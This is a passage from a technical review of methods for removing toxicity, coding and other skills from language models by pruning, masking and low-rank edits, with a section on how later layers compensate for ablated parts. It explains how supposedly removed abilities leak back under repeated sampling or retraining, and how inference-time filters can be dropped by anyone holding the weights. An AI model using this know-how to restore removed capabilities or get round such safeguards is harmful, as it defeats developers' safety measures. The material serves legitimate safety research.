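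Asking repeatedly can also bring out what remains of a removed capability. A model that gives a toxic answer one time in twenty has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of giving at least one in 64 attempts. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models that had supposedly unlearned certain facts. Most appeared to have forgotten them when they always chose the most likely token, but the chance of a leak rose quickly with repeated sampling.

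A leaked answer doesn't prove that a model retained the information, either. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, unlearned models failed at first to give a bus route's new number but gave it in one of 64 samples. A comparison model retrained without the relevant news article did the same.

A high loss also doesn't prove that an ability is gone. Joint fine-tuning raised the loss on toxic text to 11.8, but GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so guessing at random would give a loss of only 10.8. Since the fine-tuned model predicts ordinary text well, it must be recognising toxic text and then avoiding the right tokens, even common ones like "the". That probably also explains why it breaks down on ordinary text that follows an insult. A model trained on filtered data would still predict most of a 4chan comment reasonably well, so its loss would be a better target than simply a high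 loss.

The cuts are also easy to undo. Li and colleagues apply them while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the cuts.

### Few options and no interpretation

Li and colleagues argue for cutting edges mainly on the grounds of *limited expressivity*, meaning that a mask can change the model in far fewer ways than fine-tuning can. GPT-2 Small has over 100 million parameters, enough to memorise a small set of toxic examples. Joint fine-tuning trains the model to predict text badly in the toxic set and well in OpenWebText, which also contains some toxic text. The model could do both by memorising the comments in the toxic set, without changing how it handles toxicity in general. A mask with 11,611 on-off switches has much less room for memorising and has to rely on distinctions the network already makes.

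The digit experiment fits this argument, since 30 examples were enough to affect 3s the network had never seen. But the fine-tuned GPT-2 didn't memorise its examples, perhaps because Li and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning early. It did badly on new toxic text as well, and its fault was that the change spread to harmless text. Limited expressivity may have protected the ablated model from that, but it may also be why toxicity fell by only 28%.

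Li and colleagues also argue that cutting edges preserves the model's internal structure because it only removes information. This is doubtful when the replacement value is zero, which they acknowledge can itself be a strong signal. Some of the effect of the 12 cuts may therefore come from the spoofing that Li and Janson later measured in the same model.

Li and colleagues found the 12 edges without interpreting the network, and they don't explain what any of them carries. They contrast their method with the usual search for a *circuit*, a set of edges that is sufficient for a behaviour. They looked for edges that are necessary for it, which amounts to a cut across every path the behaviour could take. Twelve edges were too few to cut every path, since 72% of the toxicity remained.

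In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two criteria. They choose attention heads by estimating how likely toxicity is to appear with a head's signal and disappear without it. Steering those heads reduced toxicity by at most 5.34% more than earlier methods did.

Researchers have since used trained masks to find circuits. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, scaled an edge mask up to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that training masks over nodes produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient-based scores.

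Finding a circuit more accurately doesn't guarantee that it can be removed without harming other abilities, however. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Bhaskar's method on Llama-2-7B to compare the circuit for harmful answers with the circuit for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Only 0.73% of neurons were exclusive to the harmful-answer circuit, while 43% were in both. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the neurons instead of deleting them. Even so, average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 66% to 43%.

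It isn't clear that locating toxicity first helps much. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for it in GPT-2 XL with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and measures which layers can restore the original output. The tracing identified the first six layers. Training those layers to give a polite refusal reduced toxic completions from 63% to 53%, but training randomly chosen layers the same way reduced them to 29%. Perplexity was nearly the same in both cases, although the random edits made the text less coherent.

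Tracing was more useful when Das and colleagues directly lowered the probability of the toxic word instead of training in a replacement. On about 100 prompts, 22% of completions were toxic after they edited the traced layers, compared with 19% after they edited random early layers, but editing the traced layers did less damage to perplexity and coherence.

### Toxicity and knowledge need different objectives

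A method that reduces toxic language may do little against dangerous knowledge, and vice versa. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To remove dangerous knowledge, they adapted RMU, which fine-tunes the model so that its internal state on dangerous text points in a random direction, while its state on ordinary text stays the same. Using this objective on toxic text reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%.

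They then designed an objective for toxicity. At several layers, they trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from harmless text, which gives a toxicity direction dᵢ for each layer i. If hᵢ is the model's state at the last token in that layer, the new objective minimises

(h₁ · d₁)² + (h₂ · d₂)² + …

on toxic text. The sum is zero when the state is perpendicular to the toxicity direction at every chosen layer. With nine layers, this lowered toxicity by 6 to 24%, depending on the model.

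Atil and colleagues attribute the difference to how toxicity is spread through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for different layers mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical, so suppressing one leaves much of the others. Changing only one or two layers barely reduced toxicity. Each direction also involved many dimensions, so they infer that deleting a few neurons is unlikely to be enough.

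In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in each of four models and set their activations to the values they had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 Medium but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, with the rest spread across the other neurons. Cutting twelve connections may therefore achieve less in a newer model than it did in GPT-2 Small.

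On knowledge itself, the knowledge objective gave the best balance of forgetting and retained ability on three of the models, but scored zero on Llama-3.1-8B. The knowledge and toxicity tests also measure different things. Atil and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer reliably only if it still has the knowledge. They tested toxicity by scoring what the model wrote, so a model that can still write abuse passes as long as it usually writes something else.

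## Pruning the ability to write code out of language models

Coding is a broader target than a planted trigger or a tendency to produce insults. It draws on syntax, logic, arithmetic and a fair amount of English, so removing it could damage more of the model's other abilities. It is also harmless enough to experiment on, and examples are plentiful. For these reasons, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) chose it in *Dissecting Language Models* as a stand-in for skills a developer might want to remove, such as manipulation. Their method, *selective pruning*, deletes the neurons that are much more active on code than on other text.

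### Scoring neurons by two datasets

Most neurons output something close to zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore measure a neuron's importance to a dataset by how far its activation z departs from zero there. They tried four measures:

- the share of tokens on which z is above zero
- the average of |z|
- the square root of the average of z²
- the standard deviation of z

The average of |z| worked most reliably, so they used it in most experiments. A neuron's score compares its importance on the two datasets:

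score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a neuron is silent on the retain set.

Suppose one neuron's activation averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, while another's averages 0.9 on both. The first scores about 6 and the second about 1, so selective pruning deletes the first and keeps the second, even though the second is more active on code. The method is designed this way because deleting the second neuron would probably hurt performance on general text as much as on code. But the model also keeps whatever that neuron contributes to coding.

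The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the activations. A neuron that averages 0.06 on code and 0.01 on general text also scores about 6, though deleting it may change very little. Activation is only a rough measure of influence, because a neuron's effect on the residual stream also depends on the length of the vector it adds.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Record the activations on a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions and compute every neuron's score.
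2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their input and output weights to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on both datasets.
4. Compute new scores on the pruned model and repeat, up to 50 times, until no neurons are left.

Recomputing the scores is meant to catch backup parts that become active during pruning. Recomputing made little difference in the early steps, and choosing all the neurons at once did slightly better, though the difference was within the noise.

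### What removing code costs

Pochinkov and Schoots tested three families of text generators (Meta's OPT, Meta's Galactica and EleutherAI's Pythia) in sizes from about 125 million to 7 billion parameters. They also tested RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and vision transformers, which classify images. For the text models, the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code filtered out, and the forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages.

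Plotting the loss on code against the loss on general text after each step gives a trade-off curve. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, a 5% drop in accuracy on general text came with a drop of about 35% on code, and a 20% drop came with a drop of 80%. Accuracy on code therefore fell about seven points for each of the first five points lost on general text, but only three for each of the next 15. This decline is expected because pruning by the score removes the most specialised neurons first and later has to choose among neurons that both kinds of text use.

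The same model's perplexity on code had risen 64-fold by the time its perplexity on general text had doubled. Doubling perplexity halves the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so pruning also did heavy damage to its performance on general text. The 12 cuts that made GPT-2 less toxic raised perplexity on ordinary text by under 2%, although they also removed far less.

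Separating Python from code in general was harder than separating code from general text. Python has a lot in common with other programming languages, and the retain set was code in all languages, which seems to have included Python. In the vision transformers, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else.

Selective pruning did best on narrow targets. In an image classifier with 100 classes, it reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. A model retrained without rocket images scored 90.1% on the other classes. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons lowered the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5.

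The method can also fail abruptly. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make Llama-2-7B less toxic by pruning 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After about one more pruning step of the same size, the score dropped to zero and perplexity passed 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the pruning had reached a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations. Scoring neurons by a ratio does not specially protect these, because a neuron whose activation averages 90 on toxic text and 60 on civil text gets the same score as one that averages 0.9 and 0.6.

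### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and whole heads

The choice of unit made a large difference. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost on code than on general text at the best point in each pruning run.

| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
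| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Pruning whole attention heads worked worst. On a slightly different accuracy measure, it gave gaps of 15 to 19 points in the first three models, compared with 35 to 38 for attention neurons and 39 to 66 for feed-forward neurons. A head contains many attention neurons, so deleting it removes the general ones along with the specialised ones.

Pythia is the only one of the four models in which feed-forward neurons had no advantage over attention neurons, and the only one trained without *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make networks more redundant and therefore harder to separate. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised, and that applying it to attention neurons might make those easier to prune selectively. This is plausible, but the four models also differ in training data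 and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

### What next-token accuracy leaves out

Pochinkov and Schoots got these figures by counting how often a model's top prediction for the next token in real code was correct, not by asking it to write programs. Many of those tokens are trivial. The most common ones in the Python data include line breaks, brackets, "import", "self" and "License", which comes from the copyright notices at the top of files. A model could therefore lose a lot of accuracy by getting worse at predicting how code files are laid out.

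To check whether the loss was confined to punctuation, the researchers ignored the 50 most common tokens and measured again. Pruning then looked slightly more selective, so the loss wasn't confined to punctuation. But they didn't determine whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in the format of code. In the second case, the model might still describe a working algorithm in plain English. They also didn't test whether retraining restores the ability to code, because of the cost.

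Next-token accuracy can also understate the damage. A program usually works only if nearly every token is acceptable. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-token function without an error 37% of the time. At 95% per token, this falls to 0.6%. A 35% drop in accuracy could therefore end a model's ability to write working programs, and by the same reasoning a 5% drop on general text could seriously harm long chains of reasoning.

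Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, ran the code. They took versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised for programming or mathematics and scored each feed-forward neuron by

(average activation on the target task − average on other tasks) / standard deviation

Deleting the 5% of neurons with the highest scores brought the models close to failure, and deleting 10% reduced their accuracy on the target task to zero. After deletion of the lowest-scoring 10% instead, the larger coding model still solved 79% of the HumanEval programming problems, down from 85%.

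Performance on other tasks stayed fairly stable while the target skill collapsed, but the test of those other tasks was lenient. It measured how similar the pruned model's small talk and answers to reading questions were to the original model's. Siam and colleagues deliberately left mathematics out of the comparison for the coding models because coding and mathematics probably share much of their machinery, which is also why one would expect the most collateral damage in mathematics. The collapsed models also produced repetitive or meaningless text on the target task, so they may have lost more than the target skill.

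Their score has a limitation similar to the ratio's. With equal standard deviations, a neuron that averages 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 on others gets the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on the target task.

### Why a skill spreads over many neurons

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) argue that skills are hard to prune partly because of superposition and partly because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping a skill in one place. They studied the reverse problem of how to keep one skill and discard the rest.

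The first experiment used an artificial task. Each input has six control bits and 18 task bits, and each control bit selects its own three task bits. The network must determine whether the number of ones among the selected task bits is odd. Skill X is doing this when control bits 0, 1 and 2 are on together, which selects nine task bits. Skill Y is the same task for control bits 3, 4 and 5. The network also trained on each control bit separately.

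X and Y have no task bits in common, so a network could easily use separate neurons for each. Yet many trained networks used some of the same neurons for both. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep X and remove Y by deleting neurons, starting with those whose deletion changed the loss on X the least. They pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore X to 98% accuracy with a short retraining. Briefly retraining the pruned network on Y often restored part of Y as well.

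The retraining was too short to teach either skill from scratch. In a larger version of the task, none of 40 networks learned the combined skill from two billion examples of it alone, whereas 27 of 40 learned it when they were also trained on its components. Y must therefore have partly survived the pruning. The results varied a lot with the random starting point, and in some networks pruning removed Y permanently.

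Michaud and colleagues then tried to gather X into fewer neurons before pruning. They trained the network further on X alone and added a penalty called the *group lasso*:

total loss = loss on X + λ · (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + …)

‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the vector of all neuron i's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A single neuron whose squared weights sum to 25 adds √25 = 5 to the sum. Two neurons that split the same total evenly add 2 × √12.5 ≈ 7.1. The penalty therefore favours using few neurons and pushes the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero.

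After this training, the researchers could prune many more neurons without losing the ability they wanted to keep, and they could not recover the unwanted ability at any level of pruning. The extra training was probably the main reason, since it shrank any weights that the wanted ability did not need. The method requires no forget set, which is useful for restricting a model to chosen abilities, but the retain data must cover everything the developer wants to keep.

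The penalty worked less well in a language model. Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to a model that only predicts Python files. The penalty reduced the damage from pruning but slightly worsened the model's predictions. Pruning without the penalty and retraining afterwards was more efficient.

Which parts the researchers deleted also hardly mattered after retraining. They removed the half of the MLP neurons and the fifth of the residual stream's dimensions that seemed to matter least for Python, and retraining returned the model to its original loss of about 1.3. A model that had lost the same number of randomly chosen parts reached 1.301 after the same amount of retraining. The researchers conclude that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that they could identify with their scores.

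This seems to contradict the finding of specialised code neurons in OPT, but the experiments differ in two ways. First, Pochinkov and Schoots measured the damage before any retraining, and at that stage Michaud and colleagues also found random pruning worse. Second, Michaud and colleagues computed their scores from Python files only, so the scores could not distinguish neurons used only for Python from neurons used for all text. They tested the pruned language model only on Python, so it is unclear how much else it had forgotten.

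### Shifting activations instead of deleting neurons

If a neuron serves two skills, it might be better to change its output only when the model is using the unwanted one. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, do this with a method called Neuron Adjust. They record the input to each neuron's activation function on the forget set and on the retain set, and summarise each set of values by its mean μ and standard deviation σ. While the model runs, they check which of the two distributions makes the current value v more likely. If it is the forget distribution, they usually replace v with

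v′ = μᵣ − σᵣ · (v − μ_f) / σ_f

where f stands for forget and r for retain. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the mean for code, and the formula turns it into −0.5, one standard deviation *below* the mean for mathematics. The replacement is a plausible value for the wrong skill, so the method relies on the spoofing that other researchers try to avoid.

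Li and colleagues applied this to between 0.5% and 3% of the neurons in four models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-3-70B. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill. It had little effect on MMLU but slightly reduced the skill they wanted to keep. Languages were harder to separate. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused significant losses in at least one other language.

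Li and colleagues used selective pruning as a baseline. It could remove mathematics and keep coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models wrote nonsense even after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. They attribute this to neurons that both skills share. The retain set may also have contributed. Pochinkov and Schoots compared code with the full range of text in the Pile, whereas a retain set of school mathematics problems does not protect neurons that are vital to language in general but not especially active on mathematics.

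Their second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in a layer together. It draws a box around their average activations on the forget set, extending α standard deviations in each direction for every neuron. If the model's activations fall inside the box, the program stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." With α between 15 and 20, the box in the last layer of Llama-3-8B contained nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming questions.

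Using two boxes to block programming and mathematics at once in Llama-3-70B cut the share of MBPP programming problems solved from 61.1% to 0.5%, and the GSM8K mathematics score from 47.5% to 8.1%. The MMLU score went from 64.9% to 64.8%.

Key Space Detection has the best numbers of any method here, but it removes no ability from the model. It is a filter that recognises certain questions and blocks answers to them. Anyone with the weights can leave it out, as with the cuts in GPT-2, and a request whose activations fall outside the box gets a normal answer. The result does show that detecting when a skill is in use is much easier than removing it, since the model's activations clearly separate coding from mathematics even though few individual neurons belong to only one of them.

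### Low-rank edits

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, drop the idea that a skill belongs to particular units. They assume instead that it corresponds to a small change spread across many weight matrices. For each matrix W in the attention and MLP layers, they learn an update

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where α is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices of rank r, here 2. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights, while a rank-2 update to it has only 8,192 adjustable numbers. The update can change every weight, but only in a few coordinated patterns.

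Training reduces the difference between the log-probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer, so that the model no longer favors the correct one. Three penalties limit the side effects. The most important keeps the update's output small on general text, and the other two keep the update's weights small and sparse.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with five abilities, including translation, common sense and moral reasoning, but not coding. They compared it with eight other methods, which find the ten most important components for each task in different ways and add noise to them. Their method lowered accuracy on the target task by 20 to 43 points. Perplexity stayed within 0.1 of the original 11.1, and the average score on 24 held-out tasks was between 0.47 and 0.50, compared with 0.50 originally.

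The noise did far more damage on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Corrupting the components chosen by causal tracing, for instance, lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the general score to 0.04. The difference was small on moral reasoning, where the best of the older methods lowered accuracy by 22 points and kept the general score at 0.47, compared with 28 points and 0.50 for the low-rank edit.

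Some of the advantage must come from training rather than the choice of unit. The low-rank edit was trained to preserve performance on general text, while the other methods scored the components once and added noise. The measurements are also rough. Each ability had only 200 to 400 examples, with a tenth used for testing, so a 20-point drop represents only four to eight questions. On common-sense questions, the same model lost 21 points in one experiment and 36 in another.

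Fu and colleagues found that rank-4 and rank-8 updates generally removed less of the ability than rank-2 updates, and they take this as support for the view that abilities occupy a few dimensions. But a rank-8 update can do everything a rank-2 update can, so if it removes less, training failed to find the better solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores the ability.

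### Whether finer units help

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of removing coding ability with low-rank edits. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write solutions to programming problems, trained a low-rank update on those solutions, and subtracted it from the model. They then added an update trained on school mathematics to repair the damage, and subtracted a second coding update. The table compares this procedure with RMU, the fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal state on the forget set, and with a single subtraction based on existing solutions instead of the model's own.

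| | Programming problems solved (MBPP) | Mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| RMU | 20.6% | 74.6% |
| Single subtraction | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.3% | 65.1% |

RMU removed 70% of the coding score without lowering the mathematics score. Removing nearly all the rest lowered the mathematics score by nine points, although Xie and colleagues had trained the model specifically to keep its mathematical ability. They describe the result as forgetting without any sacrifice of unrelated skills, which is hard to reconcile with that loss. In OPT, too, removing the last part of the skill did the most damage to other abilities.

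Zeroing single weights, the smallest possible unit, can remove a behavior with very little damage to other abilities. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports zeroing 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the model less sycophantic. Its score on a reading test fell only from 85.0% to 84.4%, and its score on a test of common sense from 74.2% to 73.4%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar intervention that sharply reduced harmful answers under four kinds of attack. Zeroing an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

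Both of those targets are tendencies, however, whereas coding is an ability. When Kum's group zeroed individual weights to remove coding from Llama-3.1-8B, the score on school mathematics fell by 63 points, seven times the loss in Xie's experiment on a very similar model. The size of the unit can't explain the difference, because a single weight is a finer unit than Xie's low-rank update, which changes whole matrices. The retain set is a more likely explanation, since Kum's group spared the weights that mattered for Wikipedia text, while Xie's group trained on the mathematics they wanted to keep.

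## Deleting an attention layer and watching later layers compensate

The damage from ablating part of a language model can badly understate that part's importance, because later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss. This *self-repair* happens while the model runs, without retraining. A developer can therefore delete a part that contributed heavily to an ability and see almost no drop in that ability.

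In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind deleted one attention layer and measured how much later layers compensated. The name refers to the mythical monster that grew new heads whenever somebody cut one off.

### Direct and total effects

McGrath's group used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each prompt they recorded the *logit* of the model's most likely next token. A logit is a token's score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. The model computes the logits from the summed residual stream, so each layer contributes a share.

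A layer's *direct effect* is how much the logit would fall if the layer's output disappeared and every other layer's output stayed the same. Its *total effect* is how much the logit actually falls when we ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers that rely on the missing output should also get worse. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. The gap between the two measures the compensation, as in this example with made-up numbers:

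| Contribution to the logit of "baseball" | Intact model | Attention layer 18 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Everything else | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.4 |

The direct effect of layer 18 is 2.0, but its total effect is 0.6. Later layers restore the other 1.4, or 70% of the loss. Attention layer 20 accounts for 0.8 of this by contributing more, and the MLP layers account for 0.6 by subtracting less.

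### What the later layers did

The real model behaved much like the example. McGrath's group ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

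Many late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's score, which the researchers call *erasure*. After an ablation, there was less of the answer to erase, and these layers subtracted less. Attention layers contributed more to the compensation when the ablated layer was early in the network. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers. Compensation was also most predictable at that layer, whose direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts.

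These measurements provide little information about early layers, which have large total effects but almost no direct effect. Early layers mostly produce input for later layers, and the method can't detect whether anything replaces that input.

If another attention layer supplies the missing answer, a developer has to remove that second source too. If an MLP layer compensates by suppressing the answer less than before, deleting that layer won't help and may make the answer more likely.

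### Backup heads

Researchers first noticed self-repair in single attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that a circuit of 26 heads produces the answer, "Mary". Three *name mover* heads at the end of the circuit attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it to the output.

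Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between the two logits, fell by only 5%. Eight other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called these *backup name movers*. Four of them closely resembled the original name movers even in the intact model, while the other four behaved in more varied ways.

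The same circuit contains heads that lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what the strongest of these does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, it lowers the logit of the name that the name movers are copying. When the name movers are removed, the head has little to suppress, so it lowers the right name's logit less. Two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads in this task.

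Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, and they raise the logit of any name they attend to. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy the name more and the suppressing heads suppress it less, and both changes favour "Mary".

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation, since it favors networks with backup components. But DeepMind's Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would act much like dropout, but they did not test this.

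### Single heads on ordinary text

Tests on facts and names are narrow, and deleting a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. For several of their models, they used a million tokens from the Pile. They found self-repair in many later heads across the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families.

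The repair was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the later parts restored almost nothing, while on others they restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much ablating the head would matter. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

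One cause they found is a piece of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains grows. If no other part of the network reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

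Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's entire contribution then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because they counted only the tokens where each head mattered most and capped extreme values. The replacement value also matters. For one head in a small Pythia model, resampling shortened the stream on 91% of these tokens, and zeroing did so on all of them. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a side effect of ablation, like the spoofing that Li and Janson measured.

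Another cause is erasure by individual neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons involved changed with the text. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a developer could not prevent the repair by deleting a short fixed list of neurons.

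Rushing and Nanda also suggest a broader explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer reduces whatever error earlier layers have left in the prediction. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it. If that head is missing, the error remains and a later head corrects it. As evidence, they found that backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. But some heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can explain only part of what a network does.

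### Newer models

A more recent paper, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), suggests that much of the compensation is already present before any ablation. The researchers had versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers gradually changed these neurons from their normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to their value for the opposite kind of statement, and measured how 81 later neurons and directions responded.

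A backup that switched on after a failure would do nothing at first and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 responded roughly in a straight line:

contribution to the verdict = b + γ · λ

Here λ is the strength of the original signal, which is 1 normally, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when reversed. Of the 68, 52 had a negative γ, so those 52 worked against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

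Suppose a later unit counteracts the attention layer's signal by contributing b + γλ, where λ is the signal's strength, b = 0.2 and γ = −1. The unit contributes −0.8 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.2 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). Anyone comparing only these two values will conclude that the unit switched on to compensate, but it follows the same formula in both cases. The apparent compensation also depends on what replaces the signal. Resampling from a statement of the opposite kind gives λ = −1 and a contribution of 1.2. The contribution then rises by 2 instead of 1, so the unit seems to compensate twice as much.

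These results come from a single task, and the researchers picked later units that were connected to words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. But the straight line also fitted seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name circuit, all of them counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the four larger models, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found for single heads on ordinary text.

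In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer of an intact model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. This pattern develops during pretraining. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer often added something that pointed in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. GPT-2's layers don't show this opposition, so opposition between layers can't explain the backup heads found in that model.

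Larger models may repair themselves less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the task with Mary and John in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits and ended up slightly better than before the ablation. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12.

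One reason is that the small model had more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally cancelled an amount equal to about 25% of its preference for the right name, compared with 5% in the largest model. The larger models' remaining heads also restored less on balance, but when Gupta and colleagues prevented the 34 most helpful heads in the largest model from responding, the damage still grew by about 0.3 logits. In the model with 1 billion parameters, a single head did most of the compensating.

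A larger model may therefore be easier to damage, though its backups may be harder to remove. This result comes from only one task, and DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model compensated far more on factual prompts than Pythia models of similar size did on this task.

### What self-repair means for removal

Ranking units by ablating them one at a time can underestimate the importance of both main units and backups, because a unit's measured importance depends on which other units are intact. When a main unit is removed, others make up for its loss, and when a backup is removed, the main unit is still working. Skill A in the toy network had the same redundancy.

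In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in GPT-2's name circuit. In their version of the test, ablating the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. The backups were already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as more name movers were ablated, which fits Ahmad's straight line better than a switch.

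Rather than test every combination of heads, Gong and colleagues score each remaining head u by

growth(u) = effect of ablating u with the main heads gone − effect of ablating u with them present

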